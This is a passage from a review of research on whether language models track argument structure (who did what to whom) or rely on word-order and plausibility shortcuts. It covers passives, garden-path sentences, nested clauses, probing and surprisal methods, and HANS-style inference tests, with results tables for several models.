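# Do language models grasp argument structure or rely on surface word order? The evidence from their errors

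## What argument structure is and which errors would reveal a shortcut

Argument structure is the part of grammar that links a verb to the participants in the event it describes. It covers who acts, who is acted on, and where each appears in the sentence. Readers of English can often guess this from word order, because the doer usually comes first. So can a language model, a program that learns to predict words from very large amounts of text. A model that answers correctly about "The lawyer saved the author" may have worked out the sentence's structure, or it may have assumed that the doer comes first. Only sentences where that assumption fails can distinguish the two.

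### One event told four ways

The meaning of "save" involves two participants, a rescuer and someone who is rescued. Each is an *argument* of the verb. "Sleep" takes one argument and "give" takes three, as in "The man gave the woman the milk". A verb's argument structure consists of the arguments it takes, the role each one plays, and how the sentence expresses each one. The recipient of "give" can come right after the verb, as above, or after "to", as in "The man gave the milk to the woman".

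Other phrases add information that the verb does not call for. In "The lawyer saved the author on Tuesday", the words "on Tuesday" are a *modifier*: they give the time of the event, and the sentence is complete without them. Leaving a phrase out is a useful test but an imperfect one, since some arguments can go missing too. "The man hunted" is good English, although hunting always has a quarry. (In idioms the trouble runs the other way: nobody who kicks the bucket does anything to a bucket.)

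The part a participant plays in an event is its *semantic role*, often called its thematic role. The *agent* performs the action and the *patient* undergoes it. Scholars have long disputed whether people sort participants into such categories. In *Thematic roles*, Rissman and Majid (2019) reviewed experiments with adults, children and infants, along with comparisons across languages. They found strong evidence for abstract categories of agent and patient, but for other roles the answer varied. Research on language models mostly covers these two roles, and sometimes counts a recipient, such as the woman who gets the milk, as a patient.

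A *grammatical role* is something else: the position a phrase holds in the sentence, such as subject or object. The two kinds of role often line up, and they come apart in the passive. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, started from 94 plain sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and varied the grammar and the roles independently. With the words held constant, the four combinations look like this:

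| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | lawyer | lawyer | author |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | author | lawyer | author |
| The author saved the lawyer. | author | author | lawyer |
| The lawyer was saved by the author. | lawyer | author | lawyer |

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" report the same event, though the nouns appear in the opposite order. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" contain the same words in the same grammatical pattern but differ in who saved whom. A reader who understands these sentences has to treat the active and its passive as alike in meaning, and the active and its swapped version as different, even though the active looks more like the swapped version than like the passive.

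Even in an active sentence, the subject need not be the agent. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) uses sentences such as "This vase breaks easily", where the subject is the thing that breaks. "John walks quickly" has the same word order, but John is an agent. The subject's role here depends on the verb and the noun, not on the grammar alone.

Word order is still a useful guide in English. English nouns have almost no endings to mark who acts, and the language relies largely on the order subject, verb, object, as *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) notes. A model that ignored order would get English wrong. A correct analysis combines order with voice and clause boundaries. *Voice* is the choice between active and passive, and English marks the passive with a form of "be" and a participle ("was saved"). Clause boundaries determine which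 verb a noun belongs to. The question is whether language models combine these cues or use order, or the words themselves, in some cruder way.

### Four shortcuts

I use *shortcut* to mean a rule that gives the right answer on most sentences without determining who did what to whom. Four shortcuts come up often.

The *word-only shortcut* considers which words are present but not their order. Under this rule, a sentence implies any statement made from its words, so "The lawyer saved the author" implies "The author saved the lawyer". The rule sounds crude, but Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses*, cite several studies in which language models trained on scrambled text, or without access to word order, lost only a few percentage points on many language tasks.

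The *plausibility shortcut* also ignores grammar, but it uses knowledge of the world to pick the most likely agent among the participants. Given "dog", "bone" and "chew", a reader can tell without grammar that the dog does the chewing. To measure how often this works, Mahowald and colleagues took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, removed the grammatical markings, shuffled the order and asked 484 speakers of English and Russian which noun was the agent. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural network that did a similar task in 30 languages reached a median accuracy of 87%. Grammar was therefore necessary in at most 10–15% of these clauses.

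Mahowald and colleagues left out sentences with pronouns, where "he" or "him" gives the roles away, so guessing should be even easier in ordinary language than that figure indicates. But they also looked only at a verb with one subject and one object, and guessing the relations among all the parts of a long sentence would be harder. Still, a system with no grammar could score near 90% on simple clauses from everyday text, so a high average on such text is weak evidence that a model handles the remaining tenth. Those cases matter because they include reversible events between people ("Ray helped Lu") and surprising events.

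The *first-noun shortcut* is to take the first noun as the agent and the next as the patient. People seem to use it. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, a review of research on shallow reading and listening, describes an experiment in which participants heard sentences and then named the agent or the patient. They had more trouble with passives and with sentences like "It was the man the dog bit", where the patient comes first. They had no extra trouble with sentences like "It was the dog that bit the man", which are also rare in English but put the agent first. So the position of the agent explains the errors, not rarity. Frances finds the later evidence on such rules of thumb mixed.

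The *nearest-noun shortcut* links a verb to the closest nouns, taking the one before it as agent and the one after it as patient. Writers make a related error in "The key to the cabinets are missing", where the verb agrees with the nearby "cabinets" instead of its subject, "key". Models can differ greatly in their sensitivity to such distracting nouns. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) compared several transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models) on verb agreement in relative clauses and found widely varying results, so a finding about one model is a poor guide to others.

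### What each shortcut predicts

The table applies the four shortcuts to six sentences. The sentences about the banker and the man hunting come from Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, and the one about the onion comes from Papadimitriou (2022), *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. "No choice" means that the shortcut gives no reason to prefer one participant, so a model that followed it would guess or give whichever answer the question suggested.

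| Sentence | Question | Correct analysis | Word-only | First-noun | Nearest-noun | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active: The lawyer saved the author. | Who did the saving? | lawyer | no choice | lawyer | lawyer | no choice |
| Passive: The author was saved by the lawyer. | Who did the saving? | lawyer | no choice | **author** | **author** | no choice |
| Object relative clause: The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Who did the praising? | barber | no choice | **banker** | barber | no choice |
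| Same sentence | Who did the climbing? | banker | no choice | banker | **barber** | no choice |
| Garden path: While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | no (not stated) | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| Inserted modifier: The lawyer beside the judge saved the author. | Who did the saving? | lawyer | no choice | lawyer | **judge** | no choice |
| Implausible event: The onion chopped the chef. | Who did the chopping? | onion | no choice | onion | onion | **chef** |

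Bold marks a wrong answer. An *object relative clause* modifies a noun that is also the object of the clause's verb, as in "the banker that the barber praised." A *garden-path sentence* begins in a way that suggests a reading which later words rule out. "The deer" seems to be the thing hunted until "ran" appears without another subject, so "the deer" must be the subject of "ran."

The active sentence is nearly useless as a test because both word-order shortcuts give the right answer, and sentences like it are common in ordinary text. The passive can reveal that a model relies on word order, but not whether it picks the first noun or the nearest one, since both give "author". The banker sentence can separate the two shortcuts if the researcher asks both who praised and who climbed. A model that picks the first noun gets the praising question wrong, and one that picks the nearest noun gets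 the climbing question wrong. Every shortcut fails on the garden-path sentence, so an error there doesn't show what went wrong. That sentence also doesn't state what the man was hunting, so a reader who answers "yes" may be making a reasonable guess.

A model that correctly answers that the onion did the chopping has used word order rather than plausibility, but the first-noun shortcut would give the same answer. Wrong answers can be ambiguous too. *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* reports that many people name the dog as the biter in "The dog was bitten by the man", and gives two possible reasons, that the dog comes first and that dogs usually do the biting. Adding "The man was bitten by the dog" and "The man bit the dog" can separate these explanations. The first-noun shortcut gets the first of these added sentences wrong and the second right, while the plausibility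 shortcut does the reverse.

How often a model errs matters as much as where it errs. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested models that accept both images and text, but one part of the study gave them only a sentence and asked which of two people performed the action. On 24 English passives such as "Blue is pushed by red", Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly on only 4 (16.7%). Guessing would give about 50%, so a score this low means the model was systematically picking the wrong person, as a rule based on word order predicts. Another small model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, scored 11.4%, while the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B got every passive right.

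A perfect score on passives does not rule out a shortcut, though. Suppose a model follows the first-noun shortcut with one patch: if the word "by" appears, reverse the roles. It will pass every passive in the table but misread "The author was saved by midnight", taking midnight as the rescuer. More patches would handle more sentences, and at some point a rich enough set of patches is a grammar, so I doubt there is a sharp line. The practical test is whether the model also succeeds on constructions that no simple patch would cover.

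### Asking, measuring and looking inside

The most direct method is to give a model a sentence and a question, and score the answer. Amouyal and colleagues put a few solved examples before each question, none of which used the difficult constructions, and repeated most questions with eight versions of the prompt to average out the effects of wording. They also paired every hard sentence with an easy one, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". If a model also fails on the easy version, the difficult construction is not the cause of its failure.

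A second method skips the question. *Surprisal* measures how unexpected a model finds a word *w* after a context *c*:

S(w, c) = −log₂ P(w | c)

A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/64 has 6. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared the verb "served" after "which customer the waitress" and after "which waitress the customer". They subtracted the surprisal in the sensible context from the surprisal in the odd one:

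surprisal effect = S(verb, implausible context) − S(verb, plausible context)

If "served" had the two probabilities above, the effect would be 6 − 3 = 3 bits. The two sentences form a *minimal pair*, meaning that they differ only in the feature under test, so we can work out what effect each shortcut predicts. Both contexts contain the same words, so the word-only and plausibility shortcuts predict an effect of about zero. The first-noun shortcut, applied inside the clause, makes the customer the server in the sensible version and so predicts a negative effect. The nearest-noun shortcut makes the waitress the server in that version and predicts a positive effect, as a correct analysis does. A positive effect on this pair therefore rules out the other three shortcuts but not the nearest-noun shortcut.

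The third method looks inside the network. At each of its layers, or stages of processing, a model represents a word as a long list of numbers, *h*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from those numbers. For a yes-or-no property a common form is

P(property | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues trained one probe per layer to tell whether a verb fitted its context. They kept the sensible and the odd version of each item together, both in the training data or both in the test data, so that the probe could not simply match a verb to its twin.

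Probes can also learn shortcuts. Denning and colleagues point out that a classifier could decide whether two sentences share the same roles just by checking whether the nouns have swapped places and whether exactly one sentence contains "by". They therefore trained their probes on ten sentence constructions and tested them on two others.

Researchers also examine *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. For instance, a head might lead "saved" to draw heavily on "lawyer" wherever "lawyer" appears in the sentence. In models that read from left to right, a word can draw only on itself and earlier words, but in BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, it can also draw on later ones.

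### Present, used and reported

These methods do not measure the same thing, and much disagreement about what models understand comes from treating them as if they did.

Information about roles is *present* in a network if a probe can recover it from the network's internal activity. But a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, either, because it may be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

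A model *uses* information if the information makes a difference to what the model does. To test this, researchers remove or alter the information inside the network and check whether the output changes. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that the property found by the probe affected the model's behaviour in some experiments but did not reliably do so in others. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) identifies two weaknesses in these interventions. They may be incomplete, leaving traces from which the model can still recover the property, or unselective, damaging other properties that tend to occur with it. For example, if a network's answers get worse after someone erases "agent", the reason may be that "subject" was erased too.

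Information is *reported* if the model gives it when asked. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) distinguishes direct measurements of probability from prompts that ask for a judgement about language, and concludes that the prompts can't replace the measurements. Denning and colleagues give one reason the two differ. To answer "Who is the agent of this sentence?", a model has to understand the question and know what "agent" means, as well as know who did what. It can also get the right answer through a shortcut or a remembered pattern.

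In Abtahi and Maksud's results, Qwen3-VL-8B named the wrong person on most English passives but did much better at judging whether such a sentence matched a picture. People show a similar difference between tasks. Frances describes a study in which German listeners made mistakes when asked who did what in a sentence but none when asked whether the event was plausible, even though judging plausibility requires assigning the roles.

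## Comprehension questions about sentences that invite a wrong reading

For decades, psychologists have asked people questions about sentences that push readers towards a wrong answer. Researchers now give language models the same sentences and questions, and much of the disagreement over what models understand is about how to interpret the answers.

### The man and the deer

In the earlier garden-path sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader who reaches "ran" has to detach "the deer" from "hunted", end the "while" clause after "hunted", and start the main clause at "the deer". "Hunted" then has one stated argument, the man.

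People often only partly correct a wrong first reading. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, describe experiments from 2001 in which readers took the noun as the subject of the second verb but still believed it was also the object of the first. Their own study tried to find out why. The syntax may be hard to repair. Readers may link a noun to any verb that makes sense with it, whatever the grammar, as "deer" does with "hunt". Or readers may look for an object after a verb like "hunt" because hunting always has a quarry, whereas "the boy washed" needs no object because it means he washed himself.

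Each idea suggests a change to the sentence. Moving the main clause to the front ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted") removes the need to revise a first reading. Replacing "deer" with "child" makes the wrong reading implausible. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" uses a verb that is complete without an object. Ten native English speakers answered each question. They were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" but only 37.0% of the time on questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", where the study counted "no" as correct.

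All three changes helped people, and making the noun implausible helped most. Moving the clause helped a lot with verbs like "wash", but with verbs like "hunt" and a plausible noun, the gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

The models behaved much the same way. The scores below, in per cent, come from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, averaged over eight prompts.

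| Model | Hunted the deer: garden path | Reordered | Hunted the child: garden path | Reordered | Washed the dog: garden path | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.7 | 15.7 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 22.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 12.1 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 38.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 22.9 | 33.4 | 80.7 | 91.8 | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| o1-preview | 68.0 | 43.6 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 99.2 |

Changing the noun raised GPT-4o's score from 17.2% to 79.2% on sentences with the same grammar. Reordering the clauses while keeping the same words did not improve its score. So on sentences like the one about the deer, the score mostly measures how likely the event is. The "washed" sentences are better evidence about structure. In these, the verb determines the answer (the boy washed himself), and GPT-4 answered correctly 82.5% of the time when the order was easy and 22.3% of the time when it was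 misleading. Plausibility can't explain that drop, because the boy and the dog are in both versions.

Amouyal and colleagues also tested the models without a yes-or-no question, by asking them to split each sentence in two. The deer sentence should become "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." An answer failed if it put the deer in the same sentence as the hunting. Every model did worse on garden paths than on the reordered versions, where almost all of them scored above 90%. Yet many of the same models answered "yes" when asked whether the man in the reordered sentence had hunted the deer. A model that keeps the deer out of the hunting clause and still answers "yes" has the grammar right but is guessing about what the man hunted.

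Pictures gave weaker support. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew the man hunting the deer more often when the sentence was a garden path and when the event was plausible. But a sentence can leave open what the man is hunting, which is hard to do in a picture, and the pictures from three other generators were too poor to use.

### Seven structures and thirty-one models

In October 2025 Amouyal and colleagues extended the test to seven kinds of difficult sentence and 31 models from five families: OpenAI's models, Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They used 45 sets of subject/object garden paths like the one about the deer, 24 sets with similar nouns, and 40 sets of each of the other five kinds. Each set paired a hard sentence with an easy one. Ten people answered each item. Each person saw only one sentence and answered one question,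 so they couldn't learn from earlier sentences how to avoid the wrong reading.

The table gives the percentage of expected answers. Users can't switch reasoning off in OpenAI's reasoning models, so the GPT-5 scores are for low reasoning effort. The last column gives the change in percentage points at high effort.

| Structure and question | People | GPT-5, hard sentence | GPT-5, easy version | GPT-5, change at high effort |
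|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? (No) | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | +55 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? (No) | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | +36 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? (No) | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | +47 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? (No) | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | +29 |
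| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? (The teacher) | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 0 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? (No) | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | −1 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? (Yes) | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | −1 |

The first four rows contain garden-path sentences. In "The complex houses married soldiers", the word "houses" looks like a noun but is the verb. In the sentence about the chef, "hired" looks like the main verb until the reader reaches "worked" and sees that somebody hired the chef. The head-injury sentence tests negation more than argument structure. It literally implies that people may ignore any head injury, but most readers take it to mean the opposite.

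People averaged 28.3% over all seven structures, and no structure was much harder than the rest. GPT-5, by contrast, averaged 46.8% on the four garden-path structures and 93.7% on the other three. OpenAI's o3 showed the same split, with 66.5% and 87.3%. The Llama models did not show it consistently, and neither did the weakest models, which did poorly on most structures.

### Which wrong answers are mistakes?

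GPT-5's 32% on the deer sentence is weak evidence that it failed to recover from the garden path, because it scored only 27% on the easy version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path. People also did poorly on these easy versions, at 19.1%. Some of the "yes" answers may be reasonable guesses. Amouyal and colleagues count only "no" as right, but they concede in their earlier study that the accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "Not necessarily".

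The policeman sentence has the same problem. Adding "that" ("The policeman saw that the lights were off") removes the garden path, but GPT-5 still gave the expected "no" only 53% of the time. Grammatically, he saw a state of affairs, but somebody who sees that the lights are off has probably seen the lights. The answer is clearer for other sentences of this type. In "The president declared war was not an option", nobody has declared war.

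Most of the evidence for misreading comes from the other two types of garden path. Compared with the easy versions, GPT-5 scored 35 points lower on the sentence about the complex and 33 points lower on the one about the chef. It scored 5 points higher on the sentence about the deer and 8 points lower on the one about the policeman. The 46.8% figure therefore combines real misreadings with answers that many careful people would defend.

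A second problem is that the expected answer is "no" in the examples of all four garden-path types, so a model that tends to say "no" would score well on them. Llama 3.2 11B Instruct scored 65.7% on garden paths, far above GPT-5 at low effort, but only 33% on the head-injury sentences, where the expected answer is "yes". A bias towards "no" would produce this pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove there is one. The earlier study guarded against such a bias by also asking a simple question with the answer "yes" about every sentence.

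People and models were tested under different conditions. People read one word at a time, each shown for 400 milliseconds and followed by a 100-millisecond blank, so the ten-word deer sentence took five seconds. They couldn't look back, and they had five more seconds to answer before the response was marked wrong. The models got the whole sentence and the question together. Part of the gap between GPT-5's 98% on doubly nested clauses and people's 32.3% therefore comes from the conditions. The human scores measure what people grasp from a single quick reading, and are weak evidence of what they can work out with time.

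In what psychologists call *good-enough* processing, a reader builds a representation only as detailed as the task requires, which saves effort but sometimes produces errors. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, measured this with 7,680 pairs of sentences and questions and 304 English speakers, who read each sentence at their own pace before it disappeared. Overall accuracy was 86.6%. It fell from 92.8% when the text described one event to 80.9% when it described three.

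Nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from questions whose answer was "no". Accuracy on those fell from 86.9% to 67.3% as events were added, while accuracy on "yes" questions stayed above 94%. Asami and Sugawara think that people under load remember the words but skip the detailed syntax, so "yes" seems right when a question repeats the sentence's words. This is close to the word-only shortcut. Plausibility made little difference here (87.9% against 85.4%), unlike in the garden-path study, so people seem to read shallowly in different ways depending on the task.

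Asami and Sugawara also compared 24 versions of BERT that differed in size. Versions with fewer layers or attention heads showed the human-like pattern of errors about as well as the full model did.

### Why nested clauses trouble strong models less

"The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" is hard for people because they have to hold three nouns in memory before reaching a verb, then pair them up from the inside out: the student liked the teacher, the teacher called the man, and the man sat. Similar nouns cause a related difficulty. A reader trying to recall "banker" may retrieve "barber" because both are occupations. But neither difficulty leads the reader into a false analysis that has to be undone.

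A transformer stores a representation of every earlier word and can consult any of them at each step, so it should have little trouble keeping track of three nouns until their verbs arrive. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses and similar nouns strain working memory, where models have more capacity than people, whereas a garden-path sentence requires discarding a reading already formed. They leave testing this to later work.

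The models' ease with nesting has limits, though. The question in these items always concerns the innermost clause, so the words "the teacher that the student liked" are enough to answer it. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked about every participant in sentences with one to six embedded clauses. They made half of the sentences plausible and, in the other half, paired each noun with a verb that suits a different noun, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted".

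Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, answered the easy questions (who did what) correctly 99.2% of the time when a plausible sentence had one embedded clause and 80.9% of the time when it had six. For implausible sentences, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 43.0%. The plausible and implausible sentences had the same grammar, so the model was relying partly on plausibility instead of syntax, and more so as the nesting deepened. The implausible sentences also use unfamiliar combinations of words, which may lower accuracy by itself. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that unfamiliar combinations are part of what makes a sentence implausible.

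*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) is the most direct test so far of the conjecture about discarding. A left-to-right transformer draws only on earlier words, so it computes its representation of "the deer" while the deer still looks like the object of "hunted". Representations from "ran" onward can reflect the corrected analysis, but the one for "the deer" does not change.

Ding asked whether the leftover wrong reading influences what comes next, in open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model read a garden-path sentence and then a fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured how strongly the model preferred to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed", and subtracted the effects of the missing comma and of the particular verb. In 22 models, the garden path raised this preference by 0.72 nats on average, roughly doubling the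 odds. That was 76% of the increase produced by a sentence in which the noun really was the object.

To find where the false reading persists, Ding replaced the network's internal states for "the deer" with those from "While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods", where the comma rules out the wrong reading. On average, this left only 37% of the effect, and almost none in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" instead left the effect intact. So the false reading persists in the representation of the noun, as the conjecture predicts.

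Nobody has yet shown that the leftover reading causes the wrong answers. The models in Ding's study answered that the man hunted the deer much more often after the garden path than after the version with a comma. This is a cleaner comparison than reordering the clauses, because only the comma changes. But the sentences that left the strongest trace of the leftover reading were not the ones that produced the most wrong answers. Across items, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 to 0.15 in the ten models that passed the control questions.

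### What reasoning changes

Letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers helped a lot on some structures and not on others. At high effort, GPT-5 gained 55 points on the subject/object garden paths, and its average over all seven structures rose to 88.9%, the highest in the study. It had little room to improve on nested clauses and similar nouns, where it was already near 100%. Qwen3-32B gained 44 points on sentences like the one about the policeman but nothing on sentences like the one about the deer.

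Small models often did worse with reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B lost 25.7 points on average and 51 on sentences like "The complex houses married soldiers". The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored lower on six structures but gained 61 points on doubly nested clauses. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only when the underlying model is strong enough. The reasoning results come from single runs, while the others are averaged over eight prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

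Ding's results suggest one reason why reasoning might help with garden paths in particular. A model that writes "the deer ran, so the deer is the subject" produces new words after the point where the sentence's structure becomes clear, and the representations of those words can encode the corrected reading. This mechanism is a guess that neither study tested. Some of GPT-5's gain may also come from treating the question as a strict logic puzzle and answering "no" whenever the text doesn't state something. On the deer sentence, that strategy is hard to distinguish from better parsing, so a gain there is weaker evidence of better parsing than the 29-point gain on the chef sentence.

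The nested sentences give clearer evidence, because their answers don't depend on what the questioner counts as implied. With six embedded clauses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning correctly answered 94.6% of the easy questions on plausible sentences and 91.9% on implausible ones. Without reasoning, the gap was 38 percentage points. With reasoning, this model can evidently follow the structure even when the sentence is implausible.

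Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 used the time less well, gaining more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues found in the models' written reasoning that Gemini chose a verb for "the bicycle" on the grounds that bicycles cycle, although the syntax made "orbited" its verb. Asked about another sentence, Gemini declined to name the teacher as the one who had read a mailman his rights. DeepSeek answered the same question correctly after 3,498 tokens (pieces of words), and Claude did so after 601. Reasoning also sometimes led to errors on easy questions. When asked how many participants a sentence had, Claude and DeepSeek both started with the correct number and then abandoned it.

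### Models are less surprised than people

People read garden-path sentences more slowly and understand them less accurately. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", where somebody fed lamb to the girl, readers slow down when they reach "was". In an experiment with 2,000 participants, the delay was more than 300 milliseconds over three words, compared with the clear version, "The girl who was fed the lamb was upset".

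If the delay came simply from how unexpected the words are, a language model's surprisal should predict it. It doesn't come close. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, go through the arithmetic with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Its surprisal over those words is about 4 bits higher in the garden path. On ordinary sentences each extra bit goes with roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time. That predicts

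4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms,

which is nearly forty times too small.

One explanation is that models keep several readings of a sentence open at once while people commit to one. Timkey and colleagues tested this with a kind of network that builds explicit grammatical trees, varying how many competing trees it could keep from one to a thousand. Keeping only a few trees made the garden-path sentences more surprising. But the predicted delay stayed far below the human one, even when they removed every tree with the correct reading. They suspect that people spend time on a separate step of reanalysis, which a word's probability doesn't capture.

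Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, suggest that the mismatch between surprisal and human reading times may come from the models' probabilities. They fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal matched people's reading times on garden-path sentences. The model then predicted the human slowdown on sentences and verbs that weren't in that training, got better at predicting reading times for ordinary text, and kept its general abilities. So a neural language model can produce surprisal that matches human garden-path effects. But because they fitted the model to human delays, the result doesn't show that a model trained only on text would do the same. They also ask what evidence could now count against surprisal theory.

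Because of this gap, neither measure should be used in place of the other to judge whether a model grasps argument structure. A model can show only mild surprisal at "ran", because it had already given that continuation some probability, and still answer that the man hunted the deer.

### A missing operation, or a human habit?

Some researchers take comprehension errors as proof that models lack something basic. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 questions with common verbs and proper names. One question was whether Mary had deceived Lucy, given the statement "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". They asked seven models each question three times, both with and without an instruction to answer in one word, and asked 400 people the same questions.

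These questions test argument structure. A model that took the first noun of every clause as the agent would treat Lucy as the one who deceived Mary, and would answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes". The seven models together did no better than chance, and they often changed their answers when asked again. Bard scored below chance, Llama 2 and Falcon reached 66%, and ChatGPT-4 did best at 83%. People mostly answered correctly and rarely changed their answers, and 51 of them made no mistakes.

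Dentella and colleagues argue that the models may lack a compositional operator, a process that builds a sentence's meaning from its parts and the way grammar combines them. They acknowledge that people also make mistakes, but say that people can get the sentence right on reflection and that models' errors have no comparably simple explanation.

The data were always weak support for such a broad claim. An average over seven systems, some far better than others, doesn't show a limit that all of them share, and a system that couldn't combine meanings at all would be unlikely to score 83%. The test is also old: Dentella and colleagues ran nearly all of it in December 2023. Later models handle harder structures. GPT-4.1 scored 90% on Amouyal and colleagues' doubly nested sentences and GPT-5 scored 98%, and the larger models in Abtahi and Maksud's study got every simple passive right. The argument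 from reflection no longer holds up either, since GPT-5 with more reasoning recovers from most garden paths. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its remaining errors are a poor guide to current models.

Similar errors could instead suggest that models and people process sentences in similar ways. Amouyal and colleagues found that larger models' order of difficulty for the seven structures was closer to people's. The correlation reached 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. In their earlier study, they suggested that wrong answers, wrong paraphrases and wrong pictures overlap because of shared mechanisms.

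Rankings of seven items can agree for many reasons, however. On the sentences that both people and models find hardest, the wrong answer is also the plausible one, so any reader who knows about men and deer will be drawn to it, however that reader processes syntax. Similar rankings can also hide large differences in accuracy. People did badly on every structure, while the strongest models did badly only on garden paths. Past a certain strength, models even stop doing worse on the hard sentences than on the easy ones, as o3 at high effort did with sentences like the one about the chef. If human-like errors were a sign of human-like processing, the most accurate models would therefore process sentences least like people.

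## Inference tests in which shared words or familiar patterns point to the wrong answer

Inference tests leave less room for argument than questions like whether the man hunted the deer, because a sentence often suggests more than it states. A researcher gives a model two sentences and asks whether the first (the *premise*) implies the second (the *hypothesis*). "The lawyer saved the author" implies "The author was saved by the lawyer" but not "The author saved the lawyer". To answer such questions reliably, a model has to work out who did what in both sentences, but it doesn't need to know what an agent is.

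Most inference tests have three possible answers: the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The standard training material is MNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs that crowd workers helped to write. BERT answered 84% of MNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with about 92% for people, so it looked close to human understanding.

### Three traps

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models got much of that score by answering "yes" whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Among the MNLI training pairs that fit this description, the premise implies the hypothesis in 2,158 and does not in 261, so the rule is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those by checking for "not".

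They then built a test, HANS, on which the rule fails half the time. It has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence patterns, and it targets three rules:

- *Shared words*: a premise implies anything made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Shared sequence*: a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" then implies "The actor danced".
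- *Shared constituent*: a premise implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" then implies "The artist slept".

A hypothesis that repeats a complete clause from the premise also repeats an unbroken run of words, and any such run consists of shared words. A model that relies only on shared words therefore makes all three kinds of error. The table shows some of the sentence types in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, with the proportion that BERT got right after training on MNLI.

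| Trap | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | Source of the difficulty | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Swapped roles | 0% |
| Shared words | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | Swapped roles, passive | 0% |
| Shared words | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | Swapped roles, subordinate clause | 18% |
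| Shared sequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | Modifier | 6% |
| Shared sequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | Subordinate clause | 1% |
| Shared sequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | Garden path | 10% |
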